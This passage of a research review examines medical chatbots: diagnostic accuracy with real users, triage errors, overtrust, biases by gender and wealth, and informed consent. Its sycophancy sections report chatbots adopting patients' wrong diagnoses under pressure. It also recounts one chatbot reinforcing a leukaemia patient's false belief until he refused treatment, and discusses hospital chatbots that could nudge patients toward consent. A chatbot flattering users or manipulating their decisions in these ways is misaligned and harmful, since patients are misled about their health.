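| Participant picks the right course of action | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

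The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, but both did about equally well at choosing what to do. Overall, participants chose the right course of action 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

The trial participants were acting out scenarios. Someone with a real headache knows things about it that no scenario mentions and has more reason to keep asking questions, but may also be frightened or in too much pain to type. The control group could search the web, so the trial compares chatbots with search engines rather than with no help at all.

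### Where the accuracy is lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, and in about 69% when they had only what participants told them. Participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The first drop is about 26 percentage points and the second at least 34, so the larger loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

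The first drop is partly due to missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the participant's first message left out important details. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invited narrow answers. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

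The second drop occurs when participants choose among the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. If a chatbot tells the worker that the numbness could come from a strained muscle, a trapped nerve or pressure that needs surgery today, the worker has the vital information but still has to know which possibility to take seriously, which is a large part of what doctors know and patients don't.

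Some participants may not have bothered to write down everything they had read, since they earned only £2.25, but the control group earned the same and did better.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with another AI model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants. Their scores on each scenario also did not predict how well people did on it. Much of the later research on medical chatbots uses simulated patients or written cases, so its results may also be too favourable.

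### What newer systems have changed

OpenAI responded to the trial by saying that it has phased out the model that Bean and colleagues tested and that current models are significantly better at health questions, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The current models very likely are better, but the old ones already named a relevant condition 95% of the time on their own, so on scenarios like these most of the room for improvement is in conversations with users. The American Academy of Family Physicians concludes in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) that chatbots need to get much better at asking about things that patients may not know are relevant.

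Google tested that idea in *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 13,917 people described their real symptoms to a chatbot in the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the same system. One let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information, using either standard medical questions or questions the model chose, before listing five possible diagnoses.

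The researchers counted a list as accurate if it contained the diagnosis that a clinician had given the participant. The four interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that let users lead. The versions that asked standard questions were right 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for those that chose their own, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians who read the transcripts of 517 of the conversations produced less accurate lists than the system did for the same conversations.

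This is strong evidence that a chatbot can recover much of the information that patients leave out, but weaker evidence that it outperforms a doctor, because the clinicians could not ask their own questions or examine anyone. Only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, and some had already received it when they talked to the chatbot, which may have influenced how they described their symptoms. The base model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is no longer new, so a current one might do better.

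Breda and colleagues did not test whether people picked the right diagnosis from the list or then made a sensible decision. Bean and colleagues' participants chose badly from about two suggestions, and choosing from five may be harder.

Doctors can still diagnose more accurately than language models when they run the interview themselves. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and language models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The physicians made the correct diagnosis in 48% of cases and the models in 27%, and the physicians needed 40% fewer turns. These cases were much harder than the everyday complaints of Fitbit users, but the results suggest that doctors were better than the models tested at knowing what to ask next.

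*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes another Google trial, this one about preparing for appointments. The company offered it to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health App and compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that led users through set steps. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations gave all three similarly high safety ratings, but found the guided conversations more comprehensive and better suited to the patient. Users of the guided agents were also more likely to feel prepared. The safety ratings are reassuring because they come from real users' conversations, though they don't show what people did afterwards.

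Researchers have also tried training users. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces to use a GPT-4o mini chatbot either straight away or after watching tutorials of up to 30 seconds each on how to start, steer and end a conversation. Trained participants had longer conversations and scored higher on awareness of their own health needs, as judged from the transcripts (2.95 against 2.34). Reviewers had rated all the chatbot's replies safe, so dangerous advice is unlikely to explain the untrained group's lower score.

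None of these trials uses a current model to repeat Bean and colleagues' comparison. The closest is a Chinese trial listed on Veeva's clinical trial search website. It randomly assigns members of the public to use DeepSeek or a search engine, then compares their diagnoses and decisions with their own first guesses, the model's answers when working alone, and doctors' choices. The listing gives no results.

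### Missed emergencies and false alarms

Average accuracy matters less to patients than whether a chatbot catches the rare emergency. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested the health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026 in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 cases, varied details such as the patient's race, and asked the product how urgently each patient needed care. In cases with one clearly correct answer, it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, telling patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department immediately.

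This figure attracted a lot of attention, but it is based on only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test with strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, the product made no such errors in 128 responses. It seems to have recognised obvious emergencies but missed those where the danger lay in how the illness was developing. The worker's back pain is closer to the second kind, since the numbness follows six weeks of ordinary pain.

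The researchers also had the product answer with one of four letters, as in an exam, whereas a patient would normally get a longer answer with warnings about what to watch for. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a response to the study, attributes part of the failure to this format.

At the other extreme, ChatGPT Health rated 65% of the clearly non-urgent cases as more urgent than they were, usually by advising patients to see a doctor when they could have stayed at home. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found the same caution in newer models. In one condition, GPT-5.4 recognised all 28 emergencies but correctly rated only 20 of the 84 less urgent cases, and on average it overestimated urgency. The older GPT-4o also recognised all 28 emergencies. With so few cases, the true rate of missed emergencies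 could still be as high as about 12%.

A false alarm is safer than a missed emergency, but false alarms make the chatbot's warnings less useful. If a chatbot sends nearly everyone to a doctor, the worker cannot tell from its advice whether this numbness is serious, and may learn to ignore the warnings.

Inconsistent warnings are even harder to interpret. In one of Ramaswamy and colleagues' cases, a patient reported suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 versions that described only the symptoms, but in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results. Normal results did not make the patient any safer, and users would have no reason to expect that including them would remove the helpline.

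### Whether people can tell a good answer from a bad one

Patients who could recognise bad advice would be fairly safe even with an unreliable chatbot. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can do this in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, later published in NEJM AI. They took 150 medical questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to the public, and had GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT, answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. Three groups of about 100 people then each rated a selection of answers from doctors and the AI.

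The first group guessed who had written each answer and was right about half the time, no better than chance. People were just as confident when they were wrong. The second group, who did not know the source, rated the answers' trustworthiness on a five-point scale. They gave the accurate AI answers 4.26, the inaccurate AI answers 4.06 and the doctors' answers 3.85. They called 87% of the inaccurate AI answers valid, compared with 81% of the doctors', and were about as willing to follow inaccurate AI advice as a doctor's.

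The word "inaccurate" is a little strong here. An answer could be labelled inaccurate because most of the physicians chose "maybe" when asked if it was accurate, so the category included vague or incomplete answers as well as false ones. The doctors' answers were also a weak comparison, because they were short forum posts and some were hard to read. Other physicians who rated the answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's and the doctors'. People also take less care when rating an answer to a stranger's question than when deciding about their own illness.

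Still, the two sets of AI answers differed in quality by physicians' standards, while the public's trust in them differed by only a fifth of a point. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study had similar trouble telling a chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but they don't solve this problem, because their wrong answers are probably at least as well written as GPT-3's, and a user who rarely sees an error gets little practice in spotting one.

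Patients can compensate by checking the advice they get. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 online workers, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 had followed the advice, but only 12 had cross-checked the information. Both proportions were lower than for search engines or health websites, so chatbot users seemed somewhat warier of acting on what they read, but no more inclined to check it. These proportions are rough because they come from only 63 users, and chatbot use has grown a lot since the survey.

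### Why an AI label does not cure overtrust

Other experiments suggest that people trust AI too little. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two studies in which 2,280 participants saw the same medical advice, described as coming from a human physician, an AI, or a physician working with an AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed AI was involved, even alongside a physician. The University of Würzburg quoted the researchers' concern that such distrust could make treatment less successful.

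Shekar and colleagues' third group also saw labels, which had little effect overall. The main exception was that people trusted accurate AI answers more if they believed a doctor had written them. Reis and colleagues had many more participants, so they could detect smaller effects. Landrum (2026) suggests that the design of a message and its audience may affect acceptance more than the named source does.

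Overtrust and distrust of the label can easily occur together, because they concern different comparisons. Suppose the worker reads one correct answer and one wrong one, and would rate their trust in each at about four out of five. A label saying "written by AI" might lower both ratings to three and a half. The worker would then trust the AI less than a doctor, as in Reis and colleagues' experiments, but would still trust the wrong answer as much as the right one, much as in Shekar and colleagues', so the label would not help the worker recognise bad advice.

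People who choose to use chatbots also differ from study participants who are shown advice labelled as AI. Yun and Bickmore found that people with more positive attitudes to medical AI were more likely to use chatbots for health. People whom the label would put off may therefore never ask a chatbot, while those who do ask are more at risk of trusting it too much.

Labels can influence physicians too. In a small additional test by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated those answers as less accurate than the doctors' answers, while physicians who did not know rated the two about equally. A doctor may therefore be too sceptical of a correct chatbot answer that a patient shows them.

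### When the chatbot gives way to the patient

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic chatbot accepts a claim because the patient made it, which reverses the usual deference of patients to doctors. The patient may then mistake their own opinion, restated in fluent medical language, for an independent one.

*Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which covers 1.2 million trials, separates two situations. The patient may build a mistake into the question, for example by asking which exercises push a slipped disc back in when no disc has slipped. Or the patient may object after the chatbot has answered correctly. Giving in is clearer evidence of sycophancy in the second situation, because in the first the model may lack the knowledge to correct the mistake.

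Researchers have only recently begun to test medical sycophancy directly, according to *MedPRESS* (2026), whose overview of such tests starts in 2025. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test for today's patients. It gave nine models 1,391 medical cases and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted for three turns on a wrong diagnosis, which was either a plausible alternative, an unrelated disease or an invented condition such as "Avernex syndrome". In other conversations, the patient blamed an unrelated organ. The patient never added any symptoms, so a model had no good reason to adopt the patient's idea.

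On average, the nine models moved the patient's wrong diagnosis to the top of the list in 23.2% of conversations. That average includes several small or older models that few patients use. The two that matter most are Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free models in Claude and ChatGPT at the time. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a plausible but wrong diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Both almost always rejected invented diseases, while an older open model, Gemma-3-27B, accepted them half the time.

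When the patient pressed a plausible alternative, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, usually to something that neither it nor the patient had put first. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its leading diagnosis in 29.5%. On exam-style cases, each model lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy. Some of this is instability rather than sycophancy, because GPT-5.6 Luna dropped nearly a fifth of the diagnoses in which it had expressed the highest confidence even when the patient only asked a neutral follow-up question.

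How often models gave in also depended on how the patient argued. They gave in most often, in 43.0% of conversations on average, to patients who claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of dismissal by doctors. These cases are hard because some of these patients are right, and a chatbot that never revised its answer would repeat the behaviour that drove them away from their doctors. But a history of dismissal is not evidence for one disease over another, so it should not by itself change the diagnosis.

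Voicing doubt without suggesting an alternative changed the leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations across all the models. A patient who asks a chatbot whether it is sure therefore learns little if the answer changes, because the chatbot may well have abandoned a correct diagnosis. Starting a new chat without mentioning the suspected illness would be a better test, though it would not reveal an error that the chatbot makes every time.

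Real conversations may go differently. The cases contained more medical detail than most patients would give, which probably helped the models answer correctly at first. Real patients may also press less persistently. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, but they cite work suggesting that reasoning can help a model rationalise a user's false belief, so it is unclear whether leaving it on would have helped.

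Manoranjan and colleagues open with the death of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia, which The New York Times had reported. In 2025 a chatbot convinced him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse, so he refused it. His son contacted two doctors whose study the chatbot had cited and misrepresented. They contradicted the chatbot, but Riley kept refusing treatment until it was too late. The account does not make clear whether he or the chatbot first suggested the complication, so his case may have begun as an ordinary error. Either way, the chatbot kept reinforcing the belief, and he trusted it over his oncologist and the two doctors.

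A patient's family can also have a small influence on the advice. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, some cases included a relative or friend playing down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Only about half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the recommendations stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable. In clear emergencies, a relative's lack of concern did not make the recommendation less urgent.

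Telling patients about sycophancy may not protect them much. Manoranjan and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which warning labels changed how people saw a sycophantic AI but not how much it influenced them. The AI label in Reis and colleagues' experiments could likewise affect people's opinions of the advice but not their health decisions, which the experiments didn't measure.

### Which patients could fall further behind

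A chatbot could narrow the gap between doctors and patients on average while widening the gaps among patients. Small differences in wording can change the answer, as they did for Bean and colleagues' two participants with a bleed on the brain. People who struggle to describe their symptoms in writing are therefore at a disadvantage, even if the chatbot has no bias against them.

Tests of whether chatbots treat groups of patients differently have had mixed results. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 17.0% of cases with a Black patient and 14.3% with a white patient, but the data are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher. This range is far too wide to show that the product treats everyone equally.

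*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) reports that three models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, gave different diagnoses and levels of urgency for the same symptoms depending on the patient's gender. The symptoms were a constant headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. A different diagnosis may be reasonable, because some illnesses that cause these symptoms are more common in one sex, but the symptoms needed equally urgent attention in every patient. The researchers repeated the question 30 times for each kind of patient but used only one set of symptoms, so the result may not hold for other complaints.

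A patient's wealth and age can also affect a chatbot's advice. UNSW (2025) describes 384 simulated consultations about asthma and unstable angina with ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot. The chatbot made the right diagnosis in 77.3% of them, but recommended unnecessary tests in 91.9% and inappropriate drugs in 57.8%. Older and wealthier patients received more intensive care, much of it excessive. They were not clearly better off, since they may have paid for treatment that did them no good. The chatbot in Chen and colleagues' hospital trial also tended to recommend tests but was cautious about drugs, so the advice patients get may depend heavily on which chatbot they use.

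Language is another source of inequality, but it is harder to assess. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a model in Japanese with simulated patients and found that it still underestimated some dangerous symptoms with settings that made its answers more consistent. The audit had no English version for comparison, so it can't show that Japanese speakers get worse advice. Manoranjan and colleagues tested sycophancy only in English, and a model that rejects a patient's mistaken belief in English might be more likely to agree with it in another language.

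Existing access to care can also improve a chatbot's advice. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added examination findings and test results to the symptoms, ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9%. Patients who have recently seen a doctor can supply this information, but people who use the chatbot because they have no doctor usually can't. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms in mild cases, and the added information did not help in emergencies.

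Training could help some of the people at risk of falling behind. In Li and colleagues' trial in China, people aged 40 or over gained twice as much from the short tutorials as younger people did. This is encouraging because older patients were less likely to use the chatbot in the Sichuan hospital. Rural participants gained 0.53 points, compared with 0.73 for urban ones. In an early pilot in the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing, only four in ten people could complete a consultation until engineers adapted the system to poor connections.

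## Whether chatbots make consent better informed and freer

Understanding matters most when a patient is about to agree to something hard to undo. Suppose the warehouse worker's back pain has not settled and a surgeon proposes a disc operation. A chatbot could affect both parts of informed consent, the worker's understanding of the operation and the worker's freedom to refuse it. Clinicians' use of AI also creates a separate consent problem, because patients may not know about it or be able to decline it.

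### How well chatbots explain a procedure

Hospitals were looking for alternatives to paper consent forms long before ChatGPT. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* (Goldschmitt, Gleim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 27 studies from 2012 to mid-2024 on digital tools for consent to routine care. Six tested videos, and eight involved AI that answered questions or drafted documents. Goldschmitt and colleagues conclude that digital tools can help patients understand procedures, risks and alternatives, but that AI does not yet seem suitable for use without medical oversight.

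Even the simpler tools work fairly well. *Digital Twin–Assisted Risk Disclosure in Adults Undergoing Elective Bronchoscopy* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of surgical trials in which digital consent improved early comprehension in 21 of 30 studies. We could conclude that answering patients' questions adds a benefit only if a chatbot outperformed a good video as well as a hurried conversation.

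*Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of AI, most of which tested old versions of ChatGPT. In 18 of the studies, chatbots answered common questions about a procedure, and in 10, AI wrote or simplified consent documents. Most of these 28 studies used experts or readability formulas to grade the text, so they don't show what patients would learn from it. Only the other five tried AI in the consent process itself.

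The chatbots' answers were generally accurate but hard to read. In one study, ChatGPT simplified its answers about urological cancers on request, from a twelfth-grade reading level to between seventh and eighth grade, without reducing their quality. Omissions are a bigger problem for consent. In a study of eye surgery, answers from both ChatGPT and Google's Bard lacked information on adverse events. In another, on spinal surgery, ChatGPT's answers covered only 48% of the content of the standard consent form, though they added details that the form leaves out.

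Simplifying a form can also weaken its description of risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) describes a Korean study in which a language model shortened the sentences in documents about liver surgery, and reviewers then rated the descriptions of risk lower. Studies in plastic, oral and general surgery found AI-written documents shorter or easier to read, but none showed that patients understood more or made better decisions.

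### What happened when patients used one

The best evidence comes from three randomised trials of chatbots. Dababneh and colleagues' table lists a fourth, but that was a 2021 trial of a decision aid for knee arthritis, not a modern chatbot. The reviewers had some concerns about bias in the three chatbot trials, in every category they assessed. They say this is mainly because it is impossible to hide from patients whether they are using a chatbot. That is a fair explanation for some categories, but it doesn't account for the concerns about randomisation or missing results.

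The most informative trial on how a chatbot might fit into a consent discussion took place in China, before knee replacements. Gan, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) call it a pilot study in *ChatGPT’s role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*. According to *Artificial intelligence fails to outperform orthopaedic surgeons*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, Gan and colleagues randomly assigned 60 patients to either a usual surgeon-led consent discussion or one in which GPT-4 answered patients' questions and surgeons interpreted the answers and put them in context.

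Patients in the ChatGPT group were less anxious afterwards, scoring an average of 10.5 on a scale from 0 to 21, compared with 12.8 for the other patients. Five days after the operation, the scores were 8.3 and 10.7. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Hip and Knee Arthroplasty* reports that the ChatGPT group was also less anxious on two other measures. Patients in the ChatGPT group were also more satisfied with their education before surgery.

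The trial had only 60 patients, so the true difference in anxiety after the discussion could be close to zero. Calmer patients also aren't necessarily better informed. A patient may be calm because the surgeon corrected a mistaken fear, or because the patient didn't grasp the risk of infection. None of the reviews mentions a test of what these patients understood. Surgeons also delivered the chatbot's answers, so the trial doesn't show what a patient can learn from a chatbot alone.

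The other two trials come closer to measuring understanding. In a Turkish trial, patients about to have coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, either talked to a physician as usual or put their questions to GPT-3. The GPT-3 group understood the risks significantly better and was about equally satisfied. In a Canadian trial, some men used ChatGPT before an appointment about a vasectomy. Clinicians rated these men's understanding at 8.8 on average, compared with 6.7 for the others. These ratings are weaker evidence because they record clinicians' impressions, and many patients in Levy and colleagues' surveys had hidden their lack of understanding from clinicians.

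Research in anaesthesia may soon provide a better test. *Conversational AI Establishes Patient Understanding Before Clinician Contact* (Ke, 2026) describes a randomised equivalence trial, which is designed to show that two methods work about equally well. The trial appears to be part of the same project as Singapore General Hospital's *Effectiveness of Large Language Model for Anaesthesia and Procedural Consent*, which was recruiting 120 people in May 2026 to test a multilingual chatbot that explains the risks of anaesthesia.

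### A conversation between three parties

Dababneh and colleagues think chatbots could change the clinician's job as well as the patient's knowledge. With a chatbot, shared decision-making becomes what they call a patient-clinician-AI triad. The chatbot explains the options, which leaves the clinician more time to ask what matters to the patient, give emotional support and help with the decision. The clinician still leads the final conversation and remains responsible for it.

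The trials so far suggest that a chatbot can do some of the explaining, but they provide no evidence that clinicians use the time they save to deliberate. In the vasectomy trial, consultations took 7.7 minutes with ChatGPT and 10.6 without. If the worker's surgeon has ten minutes and a chatbot saves three of them, the hospital may use them to book more patients.

The triad of patient, clinician and language model that Campos and colleagues describe also leaves out whoever runs the chatbot. They were thinking mostly of chatbots that patients choose for themselves, but a consent chatbot is more likely to belong to the hospital that wants to carry out the operation.

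### Whether anyone has measured freedom to refuse

The studies that Dababneh and colleagues report on measured accuracy, readability, comprehension, satisfaction, anxiety and time, but not whether patients felt free to refuse or how many refused. The closest thing to a measure of freedom comes from a small British study in which people discussed an imaginary operation with GPT-4. Of the participants, 71% felt informed enough to decide, but only 57% felt respected.

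Trials of this kind are also poorly suited to detecting a change in refusals, because they usually recruit people who already have a date for the procedure. Deng and colleagues, testing a different technology, randomly assigned 122 adults with a scheduled bronchoscopy, an examination of the airways with a thin camera, to a standard explanation or one that added a simulation built from the patient's own scan. The simulation made patients much less anxious. But everyone in both groups then had the bronchoscopy, so the trial can't show whether either explanation made it easier to refuse.

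A hospital may count a refusal as a failure. Goldschmitt and colleagues used each study's own definition of success, and one of their examples is fewer cancelled procedures. Cancellations can include patients who thought it over and changed their minds, though many are avoidable and waste an operating slot, as when a patient eats breakfast by mistake.

### How a chatbot could make refusing easier or harder

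A private explanation plausibly helps. *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* notes that patients in Japan often hesitate to ask questions because they don't want to burden busy staff. At home, the worker can ask a chatbot what usually happens to people who put off disc surgery, and whether it is possible to withdraw after signing. Timing may matter as much as privacy. The British women interviewed by Dixon-Woods and colleagues were already caught up in the hospital's routine when they saw the consent form. Someone who works through their doubts a week earlier has less to undo if they decide against surgery.

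Privacy and time do nothing, though, about the main worry in Adams and colleagues' survey, that disagreeing might get in the way of care.

A hospital's own chatbot could instead steer the worker towards agreement without lying. Dababneh and colleagues describe a study of leaflets about pain relief in which the AI-written versions had a more positive tone than the traditional ones. A cheerful account of an operation may mention every risk and still make the worker less likely to dwell on them. *Large language models for surgical informed consent* raises concerns about how simulated empathy affects patients' autonomy. People find it harder to turn down a proposal from someone who has been kind to them, and the same may be true when a chatbot seems kind.

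Researchers' choice of goals adds to this concern. Gan and colleagues set out to reduce anxiety, and The ASCO Post reports on a trial that aimed to reduce both patients' anxiety and clinicians' workload by using an AI agent before prostate cancer surgery. These aims are worthwhile, but a hospital that adjusts its chatbot until patients are calm and consultations are short will probably also get more patients to sign consent forms, even if it doesn't intend to.

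None of this research shows a chatbot pressing patients into surgery, and surgeons can steer patients too. A chatbot conversation at least leaves a transcript, so outsiders could check whether the chatbot mentions the alternatives to surgery. *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* (Sidhu, Selvamogan and colleagues, 2025) reports a check of this kind. Four general chatbots answered questions about six cancer operations, and three surgeons judged whether the answers covered the alternatives and the consequences of having no treatment. A hospital would need to repeat such a check on its own chatbot, because the chatbot's instructions could change the answers.

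For now, the worker's best option is probably to ask a chatbot that the hospital does not run, before the hospital books a bed. That avoids the hospital's conflict of interest, though the chatbot's developer may have interests of its own.

A trial could measure freedom more directly. Before booking an operation, a hospital could randomly assign patients to one of two chatbots. One would only explain the operation, while the other would also explain how to wait or refuse and let patients postpone with a single message. Someone outside the surgical team would ask each patient in private what they wanted, and the researchers would later compare their answers with what happened. Counting refusals alone would not be enough, because a chatbot could increase them by frightening people.

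### Whether patients want a say in the use of AI

Patients who consult a consumer chatbot have at least chosen to use AI, but they often have no choice about the AI their clinicians use. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports on the Pew Research Center's June survey, in which 72% of US adults said it was extremely or very important that a provider tells them about using AI in their care. About 53% felt they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI, and 63% wanted more say.

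Most people wanted to be told when AI was used, even for paperwork. The share was 81% for diagnoses and scan analysis, 72% for note-taking during an appointment, and 56% for scheduling one. People can't object to AI they don't know about, yet 46% were not sure whether a provider had ever used it in their care, and only 16% said one had.

It is easy to say in a survey that you want more information, and some of these people would probably ignore a notice if they got one. But their answers fit a wider unease about AI in healthcare. In the same survey, reported by Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, 60% were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable.

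Some people want to be told when AI is used in their care without having to approve it. Verasight's *Many Americans want permission before AI is used in their healthcare* reports a November 2025 poll of 1,000 US adults about clinical uses of AI, such as choosing treatments. In the poll, 54% wanted to give permission each time, 32% wanted only to be notified, and 14% wanted neither.

Participants in one interview study cared more about being told about AI than about having a right to refuse it. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, interviewed 20 members of patient and family advisory councils in an American hospital network. On a five-point scale, participants agreed that all patients should know how AI is used in their care (4.48 on average), but they were close to neutral on whether patients should be able to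 opt out (3.33). They wanted to hear about AI early, in plain language, and preferably from their clinician, and they wanted the clinician always to make the final judgement.

The two results may not conflict, because Verasight asked about treatment decisions, while Stein and colleagues asked about every use of AI, including harmless ones. The council members were also an unusual group. Nearly all were white, 81% had a degree, and they had volunteered to advise the hospitals, so they may trust those hospitals more than other patients do.

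Stein and colleagues propose three levels of involvement, depending on the risk:

- For low-risk systems, a written notice is enough, for instance on the hospital's website.
- For intermediate ones, such as software that listens to an appointment and writes the notes, staff should ask whether the patient agrees.
- For high-risk ones, such as systems that act on their own, the clinician should discuss risks, benefits and alternatives, and obtain full consent.

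The level also depends on what the patient would lose by refusing. If the worker turns down the note-taking software, the doctor types the notes and the worker is no worse off. But if a patient with depression turns down a chatbot proven to make therapy more effective, refusing is itself a risk, and Stein and colleagues think this calls for a full discussion.

This is a sensible scheme, but its lowest level requires very little of hospitals. A notice on a website reaches only people who look for it. Stein and colleagues also argue that doctors need not tell patients when they overrule an AI system, because patients have left that judgement to their doctors. That may be true of the people interviewed for the study, but others might want to know, since a disagreement about a scan is a good reason to seek a second opinion.

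### What happens when patients learn that AI wrote the reply

Some hospitals already use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and they may worry that telling patients this will put them off. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this in late 2023 on 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system. Participants read replies, written by either physicians or GPT-3.5, to three imaginary messages: a request for more medication, a question about a side effect, and a question about a scan that might show cancer. The researchers told some participants that the reply came from AI and others that it came from a human, and told the rest nothing. Some of these statements were deliberately false, so the researchers could separate the effect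 of what participants were told from the effect of the text.

Participants preferred the AI's text. On a five-point scale, they rated it 0.30 points higher for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt, perhaps because the AI's replies were longer and more detailed. But participants were slightly less satisfied if they thought AI had written the reply, whether or not it had. The table shows how many were satisfied with the exchange.

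| What participants learned about the author | Satisfied |
|---|---|
| A human wrote the reply | 82% |
| Nothing | 81% |
| AI wrote the reply | 78% |

The notice therefore did the hospital very little harm, even when the message was about possible cancer. But the messages were imaginary and the participants were mostly well-educated volunteers, so someone waiting for news of their own scan might mind the notice more.

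Participants who were told nothing about the author responded much like those who believed it was human. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a human author unless told otherwise. If so, a hospital that doesn't disclose its use of AI leaves patients with a false belief. The researchers think hospitals should tell patients, partly because hiding the AI would worsen the existing imbalance of power.

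Most other experiments also found that people think less of a text if they believe AI wrote it. Reis and colleagues found this with medical advice. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians could not tell AI's advice from an expert's, but rated advice higher when they believed an expert had written it. But in *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, an experiment outside medicine, telling readers that the writer had used AI did not significantly change their trust. Finding out by accident may be worse than being told. Campos and colleagues mention a patient who was disappointed to discover that she had been talking to a chatbot rather than a human provider.

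Cavalier and colleagues also asked participants to rank five possible notices. The favourite, which Duke is adopting, states that the doctor wrote the message "with the support of automated tools". This notice is short and polite, but patients may like it best because it discloses the least. It does not mention AI, and it names the doctor as the author even though software may have written nearly every word.

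### Why notice is not consent

Consent requires that patients could have said no, so notifying them is not enough. Suppose the radiology department tells the worker that AI will help to read the spinal scan. If every scanner within reach uses the same software, the worker can only accept it or go without a scan. Having the scan then shows that the worker wanted it, but not that they consented to the AI.

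Cavalier and colleagues set out three options for hospitals: telling patients about AI-drafted messages, not telling them, or letting each patient choose whether to be told. None of these lets a patient choose a reply written without AI, either.

*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* points out that AI may be the only diagnostic tool available in some places. Where there is a choice, it proposes that patients be able to choose a human-only review without penalty. To be a real alternative, that review would have to come soon enough to be useful and cost the patient no more. Patients should also not have to argue for it with the doctor who controls their next appointment.

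A common objection to seeking separate consent for AI is that patients don't consent separately to every laboratory machine, or to a doctor's chat with a colleague. Stein and colleagues reply that AI differs because clinicians usually receive its advice without asking for it and it tends to prompt an action. This reply is stronger for software that recommends treatment than for software that books appointments. A human-only route for everything would also be expensive, and patients who took it would get worse care where the AI is more accurate than the doctor.

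So hospitals can reasonably use some AI without asking each patient, but they should not call the notice consent. The notice is still useful because it lets the worker ask whether a radiologist has also looked at the scan, or complain to the right people if the result is wrong.

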